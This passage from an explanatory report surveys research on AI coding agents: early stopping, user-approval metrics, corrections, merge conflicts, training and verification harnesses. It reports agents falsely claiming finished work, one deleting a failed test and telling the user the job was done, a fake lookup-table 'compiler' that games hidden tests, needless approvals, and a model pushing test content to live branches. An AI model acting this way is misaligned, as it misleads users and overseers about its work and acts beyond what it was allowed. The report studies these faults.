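- It can't produce compact enough code for the 16-bit stage in which a PC starts Linux. The output is over 60 kilobytes where Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were unfinished and somewhat buggy, and Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker for the demonstration video.
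- It fails to build some projects, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- With every optimisation switched on, its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimisation switched off.

Gloeckle and colleagues mention that critics objected to the project's reliance on GCC for the 16-bit stage. Carlini had disclosed this reliance himself and called it cheating.

Near the end, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests on every change. He also tried hard to fix several of the defects above but couldn't fully do so. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is. The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he gave them an option to run only 1 or 10 percent of the tests.

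Carlini could use GCC as a reference only because a good C compiler already existed. A team building something new would have to find another way to divide up a problem that every agent runs into at once. Opus 4.6 is several generations old, and a current model might avoid some of the defects.

### Early stops and needless approvals

Carlini's agents could not stop early because the harness started a new session whenever one ended. In ordinary use, a model that ends its turn returns control to the user. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that the model sometimes ends its turn on long tasks before the work is done. It may close with a list of what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to keep going until the model has finished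 what the user asked for.

An agent that ends its turn with a list of remaining work has stopped too early, but it has been honest that the task is unfinished. A user at the keyboard loses only a few seconds typing "continue", but a user who left the agent running overnight may lose hours of work because it stopped at eleven and sat idle until morning.

Anthropic also lists agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, and describes this as caution that piles up.

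Anthropic warned of nearly the opposite fault in the earlier Claude Fable 5, which at higher effort could gather more information than a routine task needed or tidy up code that nobody had asked it to touch. This is compatible with the warning about early stopping, which concerns low and medium effort. Together, the two warnings suggest that a developer can't fix early stopping just by raising the effort on every task.

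Guidance like this shows that a behaviour is common enough to warn people about, but not how common it is. It probably also covers obvious faults more than hidden ones, since a developer will notice a needless question immediately but may not discover for weeks that a finished-looking report was false.

### What users approve

Arena, which runs a public website for using and comparing AI models, tries to measure agents on its users' own tasks. Its Agent Mode opened in June 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5 percent, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video.

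Arena assigns models to sessions at random. This is a real strength, because it prevents one model from looking better just because it attracted easier tasks or more patient users. The results are differences from an average across models, so they can rank agents but don't give the share of work that any agent completed. In the original version of the leaderboard, which Arena revised in November, three of the measures concerned finishing and recovering:

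- Confirmed success depends on the last time the user clicked "approve" or "disapprove" during the task.
- Steerability is whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- Bash recovery counts how many further commands the agent runs after a failed one until a command works, with an extra penalty for giving up. Arena excludes failures caused by the environment.

An approval reflects whether the user believed the task was finished. Suppose one agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks but claims to have finished all of them, and users see through half of the false claims. It gets 90 approvals. A better agent that finishes 85 and admits it didn't finish the other 15 gets 85. Arena has seen agents make such false claims and calls this "bluffing". When a request has several parts, agents usually cover them all. When they fail, they typically leave one part incomplete and, more rarely, present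 the incomplete work as complete. In October, Arena introduced a separate index that counts deceptive completion, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution.

Bash recovery has a similar weakness. It measures how quickly an agent gets back to valid commands, which is only the first step in adapting. If an attempt to write to the database fails and the agent then successfully lists the files in a folder, the count ends, even though the database still hasn't been updated.

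Arena's users chose to bring their work to a public website. The data largely leaves out companies that run agents inside their own systems and people who closed the page without clicking anything. Long jobs are also rare, with very long chains of tool use in just over 3,400 sessions, or less than 3 percent.

### What users interrupt and correct

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes why study participants took over from web-browsing agents. Some agents acted too soon, such as one that chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others repeated a useless action until someone stepped in. Agents also overlooked stated requirements, such as that shoes cost under $100. The participants were watching the agents work, so their reasons for stepping in may not apply well to people who give an agent a job and leave.

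*SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding sessions from ordinary work and marks three kinds of user pushback: correcting the agent's approach, rejecting or undoing its work, and reporting that the result is broken. In one session, the user corrected an agent that was changing the wrong animation setting, but the agent kept changing it and never checked its assumption about which setting mattered.

*RealSWE* (2026) analyses 718 opening requests from developers who agreed to let a tool called Entire record their sessions. Most of the requests are casual in tone, most are commands, and most sound confident. An agent therefore can't rely on a hesitant tone as a sign that something is missing.

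Between April and September 2026, the collection grew from 205 code repositories to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85 to 68.8 percent. A change in the rate of corrections over those months could come from better agents or from different users.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and counts a failure only when the developer corrected the agent. The paper acknowledges that this misses problems that developers fixed without comment, and that it misses some kinds more than others. For example, if agents ignored an instruction 100 times and made a small coding error 100 times, developers might complain about 80 of the ignored instructions but quietly repair 80 of the errors. Ignored instructions would then look four times as common as coding errors. The sample also overrepresents early adopters who publish their logs and underrepresents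 private projects and work inside companies.

Reading the sessions can catch some of what users miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from the coding agents used at Transluce, a research organisation. About 2 percent contained a severe case of overselling success. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

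That 2 percent isn't comparable with the false success rates from controlled tests, since it counts only severe cases and no grader checked the final state of every project. Three of the four studies also use SWE-chat sessions, and the fourth draws partly on developers who use the same recording tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate samples would be.

### Merge conflicts on GitHub

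Public code repositories record how agents' work fits with other contributors' work, even when nobody has reported a problem. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) took 107,026 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub and replayed the merge of each one into its project's main code. They found text conflicts in 27.67 percent of the requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | With a text conflict |
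|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |

Codex accounts for 69 percent of the sample, and the conflict rate for the other four agents together is only 18 percent. The differences between agents don't show that some coordinate better, because people may use them for different projects and for changes of different sizes. Larger requests had conflicts more often. About 10 percent of the smallest requests, which typically changed two lines, had a conflict. The rate was nearly 30 percent at around 25 lines and rose little after that.

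The sample's biggest limitation is that it contains only unmerged requests. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded the merged requests from their original 932,791 because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolve before a merge. The 29,609 requests with a conflict are about 3 percent of the original collection. The true conflict rate for all agent requests must be higher, since some merged requests had conflicts too, but it could be far below 27.67 percent.

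Waiting also creates conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge tested open requests against the current version of the project, so a request that had sat unread for months could conflict with any change made in the meantime. Neglect may therefore have caused the conflict, rather than the reverse. They cite a study in which merge conflicts explained only a little over 1 percent of rejected agent requests.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* replayed merges between 747 sampled pairs of agents' pull requests. It drew them from the same AIDev data that Ogenrwot and Businge used, so it is not an independent check on their findings. Neither study covers private repositories or can detect changes that conflict in meaning.

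Neither study establishes that agents cause more conflicts than people do. Ogenrwot and Businge mention that nearly 20 percent of merges in 2,731 Java projects needed manual work, but those were merges that developers had completed, so the two rates measure different things. They plan to add human pull requests from the same repositories, which would allow a direct comparison.

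## Experiments that train or equip agents to do better

Records of use can show that agents stop early or break one another's code, but not what would have prevented it. An experiment that changes one thing can show what helps. If giving an agent a list of the programs that read the price table raises its pass rate by 20 points, not knowing about those programs was one of its limits. But a change that doesn't help may still address a real weakness. An agent that checks its work poorly may gain nothing from a better final check because it can't write a working copy command in the first place.

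An experimenter can change the model or the harness. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes, and usually requires many tasks with a grader. Changing the harness leaves the weights alone, so a developer can undo the change or try it with another model. The benefit of training can depend on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit*, a 2026 comparison of models and harnesses, cites a training system called Polar that raised one model's score by 22.6 points in the Codex harness but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the model's own harness. The model had probably already learned to work well in Qwen Code.

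### Practising on changed environments

AGNI, the procedure that breaks an assumption behind a command-line task, can also produce training tasks. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sets of 8,000 tasks. Their main method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. They then tested the model on tasks it hadn't seen:

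| Training | Ordinary tasks | Changed tasks | Changed as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half changed, from different originals | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with the purpose of each action named | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Standard training made the model better at the work but no better at repeating its successes when the environment changed. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones, while keeping the training method and number of tasks the same, more than doubled its pass rate on unseen changed tasks. The model was therefore limited partly by a lack of practice with changed environments. A different training method, ECHO, also helped even though it used only ordinary tasks, reaching pass rates of 68.7 percent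 on ordinary tasks and 26.3 percent on changed ones.

For the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to the model already trained on both versions raised its score on changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 percent. Training with the instruction from the start raised it to 37.9 percent.

Singh and colleagues also tried three ways of rewarding these steps directly. Two raised the score on changed tasks by less than one point, to 38.0 and 38.8 percent, and the third lowered it to 25.1 percent. The rewards changed how often the model used each label, but the model assigns the labels itself, so it may have learned to use the diagnosis label more often without getting better at diagnosing.

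AGNI made the changes to both the training and the test tasks, which may have helped the model. On TB-Lite, a different collection of tasks, training on both versions raised the score on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent, about three more tasks out of 118.

### Experience in the prompt or in the weights

An agent that works in the same systems for months can also learn from its own earlier tasks, by keeping records of them in its prompt, training further on them, or both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with Qwen3.5-9B in four environments. The agent was scored on 16 attempts at each new task and learned from the task only afterwards, so the results measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated each series of tasks in five different orders.

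The table shows the version that kept successful attempts in the prompt until the space ran out. Training used GRPO.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to one code library (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File handling in simulated apps (21) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory (22) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
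| Faulty queries to one financial database (44) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Keeping experience in the prompt helped much more than training did in three environments, and about as much in the fourth. The 2.2-point lead for doing both could be chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The case for adding training is stronger when the prompt also includes failed attempts, because training then added 6.3 points on average and helped in all 20 series. The training method also matters, since a different method, SDPO, lowered the average to 27.1 percent when used alone.

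Agents with past attempts in their prompts spent less time looking things up, but they also skipped checks. On the financial database, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running it first. Adding GRPO mostly restored this check, and agents in the other environments still spent less time on lookups. In the price job, an agent that remembers the column names from last month's migration can skip a few steps, but it still needs to count this month's rows.

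These environments did not change, so old experience remained accurate. In AdaExploreBench, where a rule changed partway through, Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it had access to its past cases.

### Giving the search to a planner

A harness can also take over part of the work. In the system that La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a language model turns a written problem into PDDL and a classical planner searches for the plan. The model then uses error messages from the planner and a validator to correct the PDDL, within a budget of four rounds. La Malfa and colleagues compared this with the model working alone on four sets of PlanBench problems:

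| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with obscured names | 7.3% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner added about 70 points to GPT-5.4's average and almost nothing to Gemini 3 Flash's, which was already near the maximum. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner are suspicious, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 percent without it. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning. If so, a higher effort setting might have produced the same gain.

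The planner sometimes made results worse. On Sokoban corridors 90 to 100 squares long, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76 to 68 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78 to 20 percent. This could be due to mistakes in the PDDL, like the wrong corridor lengths that GPT-5-mini gave its planner in SokoBench.

### Checks before an agent may stop

Agents often check their work before stopping, but the check may be too weak. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents set up the software from research papers, 102 of 181 failed runs ended because the agent chose to stop. GPT-5.3-Codex accounted for 12 of these. Each time, it had run a meaningful test, but the test covered the wrong thing, missed a requirement or was weaker than the grader's.

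Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. They used seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The ranges below cover the averages for each group of designs, and a cost of 1.00 means no extra cost:

| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost | SWE-bench: gain in points | Cost |
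|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

A rejection was only an instruction to keep working, given whether or not anything was wrong. The gains therefore suggest that agents sometimes stopped too soon on work they could have fixed. The separate reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, a relatively cheap model that started afresh, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new program passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the program wrote a minus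 sign where the required format had none. The agent fixed the fault and passed.

Extra checking can also do damage. When prompted by the harness to recheck a deployment, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed a task that it had passed without the recheck. In another run, the reviewer confirmed a real fault, but the agent ran out of time before repairing it. Each model had fewer than 100 runs per design on each benchmark, so the averages across models are more reliable than any one model's result.

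*When May an Agent Stop?* tests a strict harness that requires the agent to submit a certificate linking every required answer to a recorded tool result. A program recomputes each answer, and the task can't end if anything is missing or doesn't match. This eliminated unsupported early stops, but the agent didn't always go on to finish the job. Both the strict harness and the ordinary one accepted all 66 runs that began with complete evidence. Of the 66 that began without it, the published totals imply that the strict harness brought 31 to a supported finish, compared with 26 for the ordinary one. The strict harness used about 4,650 more tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent. An LLM judge that read the whole record did worse than the strict harness, allowing 18 unsupported stops and blocking 21 runs that already had complete evidence.

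The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on artificial questions about small data sets, with the required answers listed in advance. In the price job, the agent could still finish with the checkout down if the certificate covered only the copied rows.

### Stopping sooner

A check can also save money by stopping an agent that has already finished. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, these extra commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs, although the agent submitted the code it already had when the tests passed in 80 to 87 percent of the runs.

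Yang and colleagues tried a harness rule that stops the agent once the same code has passed its tests twice. On 386 new runs, the rule saved 23 percent of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. They also trained the model to imitate the rule, which saved 30 percent and lowered the success rate by 1.2 points on unseen tasks. Neither experiment established that the drop in success rate was small enough to ignore.

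The effect on quality depends on what the agent would have done next:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta$$

ΔQ is the change in the success rate, r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code later, and δ is the average net benefit of those changes. Suppose a rule stops half the runs, and the agent would have changed its code in 40 percent of them. If those changes would have raised the success rate in the affected runs by 10 points, the rule lowers the overall success rate by 2 points. In SWE-agent, a harness that asks for a review before submission, u was 40 percent, and stopping early lowered the success rate by 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, u was 10 percent and the drop was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, so the rule improved its success rate.

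### Work shaped to pass the check

If an agent can see the tests that decide whether its work is finished, it may write something that passes them without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

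Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up the expected answers in a table.

The difference shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking", meaning that the agent games the measure of success, but that label is too broad, because an agent could honestly build two features and fail to notice that they don't work together. More capable models had smaller differences, but none had a difference of zero. Further rounds of work didn't reliably remove the difference and sometimes made it larger.

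Hiding some tests can expose such work, but hidden tests have gaps too. *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed check passes any error its test doesn't cover.

### Training agents to coordinate

Harnesses also handle much of the coordination between agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how Anthropic's research tool assigned agents roles such as searching and adding citations, and included instructions on how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such arrangements by training agents together, so that they would learn by trial and error to divide work and avoid interfering with one another.

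That was a forecast, so it can't show how much training would reduce the coordination gap. Researchers could train copies of a model together on tasks like those in CooperBench and measure the gap before and after. They should also pair the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, because agents that train together may develop habits that only they understand.

Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners *zero-shot coordination* and have mostly studied it by training agents with reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models can instead coordinate from a written description of the situation, without being trained for that task. Better descriptions might therefore bring some of the improvement that Epoch AI expects from training, much as sharing both requests helped the agents in ParallACT.

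### Whether better models outgrow their harnesses

Epoch AI's argument also applies to other harness aids. People used to improve models' answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt, until training made this unnecessary. Training may make some of the aids in these experiments unnecessary too. Gemini 3 Flash already gained nothing from a planner on PlanBench, and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need the workaround Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5's early stopping.

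In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this view in tests where agents repaired reported bugs. OpenCode, a full-featured harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by only 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. But when agents had to write whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. A complex harness may help weaker models with familiar work and stronger models with work that weaker ones can't do.

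Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models, but the results didn't support this. On the harder of two sets of general research tasks, changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and that of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 22. GPT-5.5's score moved by only 6 points. The Claude figures exclude runs affected by a software fault, and including those runs reduces the differences to 14 and 10 points. One of the three harnesses also had different tools, and all the models ran without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

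Individual parts of a harness can also have opposite effects. Hu and colleagues added parts one at a time to Qwen3.7-Max's harness. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the score by 5.9 points. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. An average can hide such losses. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised harness that raised the overall score but left the agent worse at harder problems.

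Independent checks are useful even when the agent is capable, because it can still misunderstand a request and then write tests based on the same misunderstanding. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even a cheap reviewer raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 6.7 to 13.3 points. A check also gives the person who assigned the work some evidence besides the agent's own report.

But better models do make each check less valuable. In the earlier calculation, where an uncaught error meant a loss of 100, a check was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 6.25 percent. If the loss would be 10,000, as it might be when the agent is about to delete the only copy of the prices, the same check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 0.06 percent.
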